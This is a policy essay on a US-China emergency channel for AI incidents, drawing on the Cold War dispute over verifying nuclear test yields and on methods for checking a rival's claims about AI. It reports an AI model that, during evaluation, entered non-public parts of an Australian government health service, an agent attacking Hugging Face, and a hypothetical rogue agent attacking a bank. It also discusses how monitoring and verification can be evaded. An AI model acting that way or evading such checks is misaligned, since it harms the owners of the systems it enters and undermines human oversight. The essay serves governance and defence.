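Even an honest government may have little information to put in the template. Elmgren and Koh describe incident reporting inside both countries as underdeveloped and warn that poor information at home could lead to confusion between the governments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from the leading American companies before release, and the Chinese regulator oversees pre-release security assessments. Officials can learn from these checks what a model could do when it was examined, but not what an agent is currently doing on a company's internal network.

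American companies have mostly reported their incidents after the event, sometimes to the public. OpenAI disclosed that during internal training and evaluation in June 2026, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. According to EconoTimes, the company found no evidence that patient records had been accessed. The incident roughly matches the bank case, except that Australia is an ally.

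The rules are also hard to assess from outside. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the Trump administration has a "voluntary framework" for companies that build frontier models, but has not published it. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report, calls it effectively a secret licensing system. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether the federal government is too. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models, but only from January 2028.

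The Center for American Progress cites a Reuters report from before the September talks that Washington had floated a different approach, in which American and Chinese companies would "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI cyberattacks. Engineers could share information faster than diplomats could, but the companies would then decide what their governments learned.

Almost all of China's leading models are open for anyone to download. MacCarthy and Schonander note that users can change such models and run them without the developer's knowledge. If a criminal group in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American bank, neither the Chinese government nor the developer would have any record of it. Chinese officials could truthfully say they knew nothing about the attack, and American officials might well think they were lying.

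The template's last field could help here. A government that says "we don't know yet, we have asked the company, and we will call again at five" is much easier to believe than one that denies everything and has to correct itself by evening, as Moscow did in 1986. Each government could also keep a list of people at every major developer whom it can call at any hour, which requires no cooperation with the rival. Elmgren and Koh would start on the channel now and improve domestic reporting at the same time, since waiting for good reporting might take too long.

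### What the dialogue is for

American experts disagree about how ambitious the talks surrounding the channel should be. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical specialists from both sides to meet regularly and explain how they test models and reduce risks. The meetings would cover only cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The two countries would not negotiate, and each would adopt a practice only if it found it useful. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China's open models.

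MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo, an industry analyst who hopes for a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biological risks, autonomous military escalation and stolen models. In July, they thought this was too much to expect from the next phase, though they suggested that each side might commit to contacting the other about urgent developments between meetings. Two months later the governments agreed to set up a channel for incidents, which is part of what Triolo wanted, but they announced no red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander were too cautious about the channel but have so far been right about the red lines.

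Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden administration, wants agreements that place some limits on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He would also tighten export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, but leave those controls out of the safety talks. Beijing has little apparent reason to accept these terms. An emergency channel doesn't require an agreement on limits, and if the governments tied the two together, a failed negotiation over limits could also end the channel.

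The Center for American Progress wants the US and Chinese governments to discuss slowing the development of frontier AI, but several of its proposals would help in an emergency even without that discussion. It suggests an "AI red phone", an agreed definition of a genuine security threat, a regular working group that includes scientists and companies, and a joint commitment to publish research on aligning and controlling AI. It argues that better control techniques give no country a lasting advantage, and that the United States might gain from publishing even if China published nothing in return, because safer Chinese models also protect Americans.

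The argument resembles the case for sharing nuclear locks, but sharing carries the first risk that Bucknall and colleagues named, because some alignment techniques also make models more useful. Techniques for containing an agent or shutting it down seem better suited to sharing than alignment research as a whole.

Chinese experts mostly favour narrow cooperation too. *China-US launch AI dialogue* summarises a May 2026 article in which Xiao called a sweeping framework unrealistic. She suggested dialogue on terminology, exchanges on safety evaluation, and joint or parallel exercises simulating an incident. Sun Chenghao, her colleague at Tsinghua University, would build on the 2024 nuclear statement by bringing in other nuclear powers and adding detailed risk assessment methods.

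Cai Cuihong of Fudan University lists incident reporting and early warning among the subjects for cooperation, but insists that China would not be "folded passively" into rules the United States had written alone. She also wants developing countries to have a say, whereas Elmgren and Koh would begin with two parties. Starting with two parties seems right for an incident channel, as long as a third country can receive a warning when an agent enters its networks.

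Some Chinese commentary is more suspicious. Asia Times (2026) reports claims in Chinese state media that Washington sought the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. A post from the state broadcaster before the September talks set two conditions: the talks should separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States should show that any rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress considers the first a sensible starting point and thinks American investigations and audit laws already partly meet the second.

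Xiao's criticism of her own government is more useful than the broadcaster's conditions. She says Beijing has asked for substantive technical talks but has not publicly set out an agenda, so most proposals have come from Americans. Chinese officials who dislike the American definitions will have to propose their own.

The Center for American Progress suggests that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and take questions, which could satisfy people on several sides of this dispute. MacCarthy and Schonander could regard the briefing as an exchange of technical practice, and Triolo could use it to prepare for crises. It would also use an already public incident to show both governments which fields of a notification their officials misunderstand. To make the exchange reciprocal, as Cai asks, China could give a briefing on an incident involving one of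 its own models.

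## Checking a rival's claims: the arms-control record

A government that receives a notification has to decide whether to believe it, however well it is written. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with underground nuclear tests. For years neither let the other measure its tests on site, so each estimated the size of the other's tests from vibrations in the ground. The instruments worked well, but the American government misinterpreted the readings and accused the Soviets of cheating.

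### Measuring an explosion from abroad

To monitor nuclear tests, seismologists have to detect an event, identify it as an explosion and estimate its yield, the energy it released. They measure yield in kilotons, each equal to the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.

A country can detect a rival's nuclear tests without the rival's help. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, reported that instruments in Norway had clearly recorded a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. Large explosions are also easy to tell apart from earthquakes, because the two produce different mixes of seismic waves. An explosion pushes outwards with about the same force in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other. The office added that over 90% of seismic events in the Soviet Union were too deep, or in too unlikely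 a place, to be nuclear tests.

Estimating the yield takes two steps. Seismologists first measure the P wave, a compression wave that usually arrives before the others, and calculate its magnitude m:

m = log(A/T) + C

Here A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, T is the duration of one wave cycle, and C corrects for distance. Seismologists average the results from many stations, then convert the magnitude into kilotons with a formula based on explosions of known yield.

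This conversion, a form of calibration, depends on the rock under the test site. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy. The cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits it well, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there. The Americans had based their formula on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where the rock also weakens the waves.

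The United States learned early, from one of its own tests, that its formula for estimating the yield of Nevada explosions could give too high a figure elsewhere. In 1965 it set off an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

### The 150-kiloton limit

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the figure because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismologists abroad could have monitored any of these limits, so the choice probably depended more on the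 American weapons programme than on verification.

To account for the difference in geology, the treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area, but only once they had ratified the treaty. President Jimmy Carter preferred a complete test ban and withdrew the treaty from the Senate. Ronald Reagan opposed further limits on testing and demanded better verification first. Both countries said they were observing the limit from 1976, but they didn't exchange the data until June 1988.

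Without those data, the Americans had to estimate how much to correct their yield estimates for the rock. The Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration protested in private. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed correcting. To avoid underestimating Soviet tests, it recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested. From 1981 to 1990, American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

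### One signal, two yields

Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a published formula for each site, with the yield Y in kilotons:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The American government kept its own constants secret, so these formulas only illustrate the dispute. Suppose seismologists measure a Soviet test at magnitude 6.1. The Nevada formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.69, or a yield of about 490 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.2, or about 160 kilotons. The first yield is more than three times the legal limit, while the second is so close to the limit that the excess could be a measurement error.

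The same formulas show why half a correction was not enough. A 150-kiloton explosion would register as about 6.08 at Semipalatinsk and 5.68 in Nevada, a difference of 0.40. Subtracting the full difference from the Soviet reading before using the Nevada formula gives the correct yield, but subtracting only 0.20 gives about 260 kilotons. The panel's caution could therefore make a legal test look like a serious violation.

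Even with the right correction, individual measurements vary at random. American officials described their method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A defence official told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a cheat could not count on such a low reading. A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and about the same chance of measuring above 600.

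Seismologists can reduce random error by combining independent types of wave. If each of Z methods is accurate to within a factor K, together they are accurate to within K^(1/√Z), so three methods with a factor of two give a combined factor of about 1.5. But combining methods does not remove an error in the calibration. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that calibrating the Soviet site and restricting tests to known geology could reduce the factor to roughly 1.3, the accuracy seismologists already achieved in Nevada.

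The office also found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 might have best estimates above the limit, depending on the method, and that even those could have been legal. The two countries had also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. The evidence was much too weak to support an accusation of regular cheating, though it did not prove that every Soviet test stayed within the limit.

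Van der Vink and Paine both worked for organisations that had helped set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so they were not neutral. But the congressional office reached much the same conclusion on the technical question.

### What the unofficial scientists did

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three American seismic stations near Semipalatinsk, according to a Russian-language history by Amramina and Pilipenko. The project was unofficial only on the American side, since the academy was a state institution.

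Researchers from three American universities had the first station running by 9 July, as Berger, Brune and colleagues describe in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The plan also included three matching stations near the American test site. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) called the new station the first Western one to monitor a Soviet nuclear test site.

At first there were no Soviet nuclear tests to record, because Moscow suspended testing from August 1985 until February 1987. But the agreement also provided for chemical explosions of known size. Khalturin and his co-authors list three joint explosions in Kazakhstan in September 1987. Two charges of 9 tons registered magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, while a charge of 20 tons, which blew out of the ground, registered only 2.7. Scientists therefore have to know how a charge was buried as well as its size.

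These small explosions showed how well the local rock carried seismic waves, but they could not reveal the yields of past weapons tests. More importantly, the project showed that Moscow would allow American instruments near a nuclear test site. A consortium of American universities then negotiated its own agreement with the academy. In April 1988 the consortium, the academy and the US Geological Survey started a joint programme, which later planned about 20 stations in the former Soviet Union.

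In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union, which seemed willing to accept them. The White House rejected the plan while criticising seismologists for having no hard data on Soviet tests. The United States had also missed an earlier chance. In 1979 it proposed an American station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet Union accepted. The United States then withheld the equipment because it had tightened technology controls after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan.

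### What only governments could do

Governments had their own forum for seismology, the Group of Scientific Experts, which the disarmament conference in Geneva set up in 1976. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War. They designed a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data, and their work later shaped the monitoring network for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. But their mandate was to find ways to detect and identify seismic events, not to decide how large the Soviet tests had been.

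Settling that question required the yields of weapons tests, which only the governments could disclose. As part of the exchange promised in the 1974 treaty, the Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of five past tests. American officials at the bilateral Nuclear Testing Talks also obtained Soviet recordings of tests from stations much closer to the test sites. Technicians had to digitize these recordings by hand, according to *RMS Lg as a Yield Estimator in Eurasia. Part 1*.

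The governments also ran the Joint Verification Experiment. The United States set off a nuclear device in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union set one off near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each side measured both explosions on site with its own equipment. Both sides used hydrodynamic methods, which estimate the yield from the speed of the shock wave in the surrounding rock.

The American version was called CORRTEX. Workers lowered an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one that held the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and a recorder measured how quickly it shortened. For a test of about 150 kilotons at a depth of 700 metres, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable changed the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons.

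Embarrassingly for the Americans, the Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. American officials insisted that the test was legal, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported an estimate of 140 kilotons from distant Soviet seismometers. The CORRTEX reading was no reason to suspect cheating, because the method was only meant to be accurate to within about 30%. But the Americans were now relying on a margin of error they had been reluctant to allow for Soviet tests.

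The American government refused to release the yield of the Soviet test in the experiment, although Moscow had reportedly agreed to its publication. In 1989, a Soviet journal published the yields of many earlier explosions, which gave outside scientists some of the data they needed. For four of these explosions, they also had recordings from Norway of the Lg wave, which travels through the Earth's crust. All four measurements matched the published yields to within 30%. The sample is small, but it suggests that calibrated seismometers far from the site could do about as well as a cable beside the bomb.

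In February 1990 the American government dropped the charge of "likely" violations from its annual report on Soviet compliance, though it still maintained that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. That June the two presidents signed a new protocol, which gave each side the right to use hydrodynamic methods at the other's test site when a planned test exceeded 50 kilotons. It also provided for measurements from designated seismic stations inside the testing country. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September. The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test in October, before the treaty entered into force in December, so the Americans never used the new rights on a Soviet explosion.

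Van der Vink and Paine think the long argument over accuracy suited American officials who opposed a complete test ban. CORRTEX requires advance preparation at a known site, so it cannot detect secret tests and would be useless for checking a complete ban. A Pentagon official wrote shortly after leaving the government that some of his colleagues saw this as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX made it easier to resist a ban. The joint experiment still produced measurements and helped get the treaty ratified. But a government that does not want an agreement can keep asking for better measurements, so rivals should settle in advance how accurate a check needs to be.

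### Agreements that needed little joint science

The United States and the Soviet Union did not always need experiments like this. In 1972 they signed the SALT I agreements, which included a freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles. They checked each other's compliance by national technical means, mainly satellites, and had no right to inspect each other's bases.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) compares SALT I with a 1964 American proposal to freeze missile numbers. The earlier talks failed, and Coe and Vaynman attribute SALT I's success to better satellites. But satellites could count silos and submarines more reliably than missiles, so the negotiators capped launchers instead, a limit that each side could check alone.

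SALT I still required some cooperation. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them, and a joint commission discussed doubtful cases. This was coordination on the five-grade scale, because the two countries agreed on what to count and then counted separately. SALT I shows that checking a rival does not always require joint research.

Coe and Vaynman find a similar pattern in the years between the world wars. The great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They reached no agreement on air forces, partly because a factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to making bombers.

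National technical means also work less well when the forbidden activity is small and looks ordinary, so a state needs more help from its rival to check it. For nuclear tests, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the United States could confidently detect and identify Soviet explosions above 10 kilotons using seismic stations outside the Soviet Union and other national means. Below 10 kilotons, a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which can make low-frequency signals up to 70 times weaker. To monitor such tests, the Americans would have needed stations throughout the Soviet Union and rules for large chemical explosions. Below one or two kilotons, the office found no convincing evidence that seismologists could reliably distinguish a muffled test from small earthquakes and mining blasts.

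One advantage of satellites is that a state can keep using them when a rival stops exchanging information, as Russia did under New START. But better sensors can also help an attacker find targets, so they don't always make agreement easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that states may be less willing to accept a new technology when it makes both inspection and espionage easier.

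### How much a state can afford to show

Coe and Vaynman's theory centres on a conflict between verification and security. Inspectors have to see enough to be confident that a state is keeping its promise, but what they see may also help their own government attack it. If no level of access is both enough for the inspectors and safe enough for the state being inspected, the states cannot make a deal.

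They express the first need as a condition on how likely the inspecting state is to detect cheating. If a secret arms programme costs almost nothing, the condition simplifies to:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG

λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in a given period. τ is the chance that the inspecting state detects the programme if it has not yet succeeded. S is the value that both sides together gain from the deal, which limits how much the inspecting state can offer for compliance. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished. The left side is the reward that the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

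If λ is 0.1, S is 10 and G is 60, the inspecting state needs at least a 56% chance of detecting the programme. If G is only 30, a 22% chance is enough. Coe and Vaynman point out that this is why a limit of 100 nuclear weapons can work with looser checks than a complete ban. A few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none.

The second need sets a maximum for τ. Above a certain level of access, the inspecting state would learn so much that it would gain more by attacking or building more weapons than by keeping the deal. A deal is possible only if this maximum is at least as high as the minimum. If inspections revealed only whether the other side was complying, states could always find a deal that both preferred to an arms race.

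Iraq shows how dangerous it can be when weapons inspections also threaten a government's security. In the 1990s the same Iraqi security office was responsible for hiding weapons programmes and for protecting Saddam Hussein. Inspectors who investigated the concealment would also learn how he was protected, at a time when the United States was trying to overthrow him. American intelligence had already infiltrated inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the most intrusive inspections, and senior American officials concluded that he must still have banned weapons. He had none, but the United States invaded in 2003. A government's refusal to allow inspections is therefore poor evidence of what it has.

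A weak state may also refuse inspections to hide how little it has. In 1932 the British Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover Britain's dangerously low stocks of war material. Ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how better-designed inspections can solve the problem. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept them at their own factories either.

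Negotiators later agreed on continuous monitoring of one factory in each country. The treaty allowed the Soviet factory to make one type of missile but banned a similar one. American engineers developed a scanner that could identify which type was leaving the factory without revealing other technical details, and they explained to Soviet experts how it worked. Soviet political leaders had meanwhile decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. The scanner required technical cooperation, but neither side had to show the other how to build a missile.

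The test ban dispute fits the theory less well. Nixon and his successor, Gerald Ford, thought distant seismometers were accurate enough for the 1974 treaty, so signing it without inspections made sense, as Coe and Vaynman would predict. However, their main model assumes that an inspecting state may miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. They acknowledge in a footnote that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain. In this case false alarms were the main problem, and the Americans could have avoided many of them by learning the yields of a few Soviet tests.

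Coe and Vaynman also argue that domestic fights over arms control are difficult only because inspections usually threaten security. Yet the United States insisted on measuring underground nuclear tests with CORRTEX, which requires a cable beside the bomb, when seismology could have been about as accurate. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* acknowledges that techniques such as CORRTEX are more intrusive than seismology. Van der Vink and Paine's explanation, that some officials wanted to delay a complete test ban, is more convincing in this case.

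War on the Rocks has since applied Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI. The test ban also suggests a simpler precaution, that rivals who agree to share calibration data should do so as soon as they sign. In 1974 the two governments agreed to exchange the data that could have prevented much of the dispute, but delayed the exchange until ratification.

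## Checking a rival's claims about AI

American officials arguing over Soviet nuclear tests at least knew that there had been an explosion, and where. In the bank case, B has only A's word for almost everything, including that a company's agent got loose by accident and that the company has shut it down. B would want to check which model it was, whether it is still running and where, whether copies exist, and whether anyone meant the attack to happen.

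How much an investigator can find out depends on access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes three parties who examine the same incident. The developer can inspect the model itself, the company that deployed it has partial access, and an outside regulator or response team can study only how the system behaves. B has only the outsider's access and, unlike a domestic regulator, can't order anyone to hand over records.

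The most useful record is probably the log of what people told the agent to do and what it then did. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a framework for tracing an agent's failure to causes such as a misread request, including the logs an investigator needs. If the log shows that engineers told the agent to test the company's own software, an accident becomes a much more likely explanation. But the parts of an agent system may run on machines whose clocks differ, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out, so even an unaltered log can leave the order of events unclear.

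### What a state can see from outside

Satellites can find large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how large a data centre has to be for outsiders to notice it. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In the one experiment they cite, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

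Electricity records are less distinctive, because paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. B would also need help from A's power companies to see them.

Chip sales show more about who owns the hardware than where it is. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it located held only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think a more thorough search may still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

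To trace the incident itself, B has its banks' network logs, which may not reveal the true source. Spies and hackers might find out more. But in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a study for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that spying and hacking can give a state reliable, continuing access to the details of what a rival's data centres are computing.

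If A names a model that anyone can download, B can run it in a closed test environment and see whether it behaves like the agent. This could help B predict the agent's next steps, but not identify who was running it. When a company offers its model only as an online service, outsiders can test the public version. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that such tests miss anything the company runs privately, and that a dishonest company might recognise the test and manipulate the answers.

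These methods are much better for counting A's large data centres than for checking A's account of one agent, because a single copy of a large model can run on a few servers, far too few for a satellite to detect.

### Methods that need the rival's help

B needs some form of access to a computer to find out what it has been doing. A's company may already monitor its own models closely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that many AI companies automatically screen what people ask their models to do and could easily add another prohibited use. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covers everything would probably be much harder, according to the paper.

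In a working paper for the American research institute RAND, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, three based on technology and three on people. Harack and colleagues consider many of the same methods and are somewhat more optimistic. The two studies appeared in the same month and share an author, Miles Brundage, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than if they were fully independent.

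An AI chip could sign a record of which program it ran on which data. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data and see only the result. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of it, and the British AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic.

Harack and colleagues think these existing features could allow a quick start. Baker and colleagues doubt that they are secure enough, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The more cautious view seems right for rivals, because Washington would have to trust records from Huawei's chips and Beijing would have to trust records from Nvidia's, while the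 government under inspection kept the chips in its own buildings.

A **network tap** is a separate device that could record what enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the device turns each batch of data into a hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint. A keeps the data, and B receives only the hashes. If B later asks about a particular batch, A has to produce data that match the hash, so it can't change the data without being detected. The comparison would take place in a secure facility, where B still wouldn't see the data.

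Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so each side gets its own copy of the signal and can check the other's equipment without both having to trust the same processor. Side A can confirm that side B receives only hashes, and B can confirm that A hasn't altered them.

B would not have to check every record. If a company falsifies a share p of its records and B checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

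1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. This works well against a company that routinely misreports, but if only one record in a million were false, the chance would be about 0.3%. After an incident, however, B knows roughly when the attack happened and could ask for the records from those hours.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They still have to show that the design works in practice. The design also depends on physical monitoring to ensure data can leave the building only through the device. A year earlier, Harack and colleagues thought engineers might design, build and deploy devices outside the chip within several months of focused effort.

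**Accounting for computing use.** B could use sensors to measure a data centre's power consumption and estimate from that how much its chips had worked. If the measurements imply 10,000 hours of work and A has declared 9,000, A has to explain the other 1,000. The estimates have wide margins of error, though, so they wouldn't reveal one agent's activity.

**Re-running declared work.** B could repeat randomly chosen pieces of A's declared work on other computers and check whether the results roughly match. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral data centre, preferably in a third country. Nothing would enter or leave unless both governments agreed, and each might keep the right to wipe the machines. They think construction could begin immediately, but admit that some security problems have no publicly known solution.

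People could also examine records at such a site when automatic tests were not enough. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors send each government only a yes or no answer to an agreed question. In the bank case, the question could be whether the log contains an instruction to attack B. Afterwards, the assessors might have to avoid working in government or for the main AI companies for years. Microsoft and Huawei offer a milder precedent, as they already let governments examine their source code in controlled rooms.

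Inspectors can count chips and check whether anyone has tampered with cameras or sensors. They can also interview staff, and whistleblower programmes give employees a safe way to report violations. Interviews and whistleblowing depend on how hard it is for many people to keep the same secret. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues expect these two methods to become less effective if AI does more of the work.

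The main differences between these methods are in how ready they are and who would have to build them:

| Method | Readiness | Secrets at risk | Can one side build it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | In use | Few from satellites, potentially many from spying | Yes |
| Chip-based records | Basic features exist, but their security is doubtful | Model weights, code and chip designs | No, because both must trust the chip and its maker |
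| Network taps | Detailed designs, not yet proven in practice | Company and user data if the device has hidden functions | Possible in principle, but A would need to vet the design |
| Power and other sensors | Simple sensors exist, but the analysis is unfinished | How A runs its data centres | B could build them, but A would need to vet and admit them |
| Re-running work | Partial methods exist, but no neutral site | Model weights, training data and code | No, because both must secure the site |
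| Inspections | Long used in arms control | Chip numbers, building layout and security | B can train inspectors, but A must admit them |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possible at short notice | Anything the staff know | B can prepare, but regular access needs A's consent |

Joint design matters most for equipment that one side installs in the other's data centres. Each side will distrust a device built by the other, the host because it might be used for spying and the installer because it might report false data. Baker and colleagues want both sides to use the same simple, open designs, perhaps developed together. Harack and colleagues suggest making the devices jointly in older chip factories. The American scanner that Soviet experts accepted for missile inspections was a similar solution. Bucknall and colleagues rated research on verification methods as one of the less risky kinds of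 research to share.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing verification tools first as a way to enforce American export controls. One method checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Enforcing export controls would give engineers useful practice, but Beijing has little reason to trust a tool that Washington designed to keep chips out of China. If the same tool is later used to verify an international agreement, Chinese engineers will need a chance to examine and change it.

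### A treaty with its own inspectors

The most demanding plan for verification comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Its *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban large AI training runs worldwide. The drafters say they are not policymakers and describe their numbers as guesses, but the text shows how many joint institutions and procedures full verification might require.

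Article III creates an international agency with a technical secretariat, on which most of the later articles depend. Under Article V, each country has 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into sites that the agency monitors. Under Article VI, the agency tracks new chips from the factory to installation.

Article VII lets the secretariat decide how to check what chips are doing. Its options include inspectors, cameras, power measurements, features built into the chips, and re-running declared work at the agency's own facility. The agency would also lead research into better methods, with help from the member states. Articles VIII and IX require another joint body, with a representative from each country, to decide which research is too dangerous and to find ways of checking that nobody does it.

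Very little of this checking would work without the agency, which collects what countries find and sends the inspectors. Under Article X, each country may still use its own satellites and intelligence, and promises not to interfere with the others', much as the United States and the Soviet Union did in SALT I.

An emergency arrangement needs nothing on this scale, because it does not have to prove that nobody anywhere is training a forbidden model. But it could borrow the provision in Article VII for cases where the agency can't tell what a group of chips is doing. The operator must then turn the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the same last resort for rival states whose monitoring has failed. Shutting down chips is expensive because they earn nothing while idle. However, an inspector can confirm that a machine has no power without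 learning anything about the model on it, so A could agree to this check even for a secret system.

### Months for a treaty, hours for an incident

Most verification proposals are designed to check promises that states keep over months or years. Baker and colleagues focus on activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume substantial political will for cooperation. On the night of the attack, however, B is dealing with perhaps a handful of servers and a government it doesn't trust.

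Even the draft treaty would be too slow. If the company noticed the agent at 02:40 and B's banks open at 09:00, B has a little over six hours to act. To get inspectors into a suspected site, B would first need a majority vote of the agency's executive council, and A would then have 24 hours to let them in. A country that only raised a concern might wait 36 hours for an acknowledgement and five days for an explanation.

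Harack and colleagues are among the few who consider emergencies separately. They judge that states could not yet verify a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies, but might be able to after five years of serious effort. They think states could verify rules on computing in data centres after the same effort. A system that detects dangerous activity needs extensive access to computations and must send credible alerts in time. They say discussion of the subject is in its infancy and warn readers not to treat their conclusions as definitive.

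Some simpler checks might still help within hours. A could tell B that it will cut power to one cluster at 03:30. If the activity on B's networks stops at that moment, A has probably found the source. If it continues, A has the wrong machines or the agent is also running elsewhere. B needs only its own logs and a working phone line for this check. Someone in A could also walk through the data centre with a camera while B's experts direct them. The study of chip exports rates this method as relatively established but also relatively invasive.

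A could preserve evidence by sending B a hash of the company's log soon after the first call. B would learn nothing about the contents, but assessors who examined the log three months later could tell whether anyone had changed it since A sent the hash. The two governments would have to agree in advance on a published hashing method and on which files to include, which is coordination at most. The hash would not prove that the log was honest when A sent it, but A would have had much less time to invent a story.

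None of these quick checks reveals intent, because a government that had ordered the attack could also stop it at 03:30. Baker and colleagues suggest judging responsibility partly by who reports a violation. A host government should usually notice one before foreign inspectors do, so its silence could indicate that it was involved. Silence is weak evidence in an AI incident, though, because the government may not know what has happened, and B may punish A for being badly informed if it treats silence as guilt.

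B will probably be unable to determine intent on the first night. It could investigate later through interviews and a review of the log, which is a good reason to agree on those procedures before an incident.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A nuclear test sends out distinctive seismic waves that no government can take back. Seismologists could work out the size of old Soviet tests from surviving recordings once they had the right calibration data. A harmful AI agent uses electricity and gives off heat just as a harmless program does, and the best evidence of what it was doing is usually a file that its operator can delete. Somebody therefore has to arrange for a reliable record before an AI incident happens.

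Koopmanschap and Barten expect the computing needed for dangerous AI to fall as methods and chips improve. The relevant sites would then look increasingly like ordinary buildings. The closest nuclear parallel is very small tests, which are hard to tell from mining blasts. The geology at nuclear test sites stayed the same, so what the two sides learned from the Joint Verification Experiment remained useful, but a test of how an AI model behaves may need repeating for each new release.

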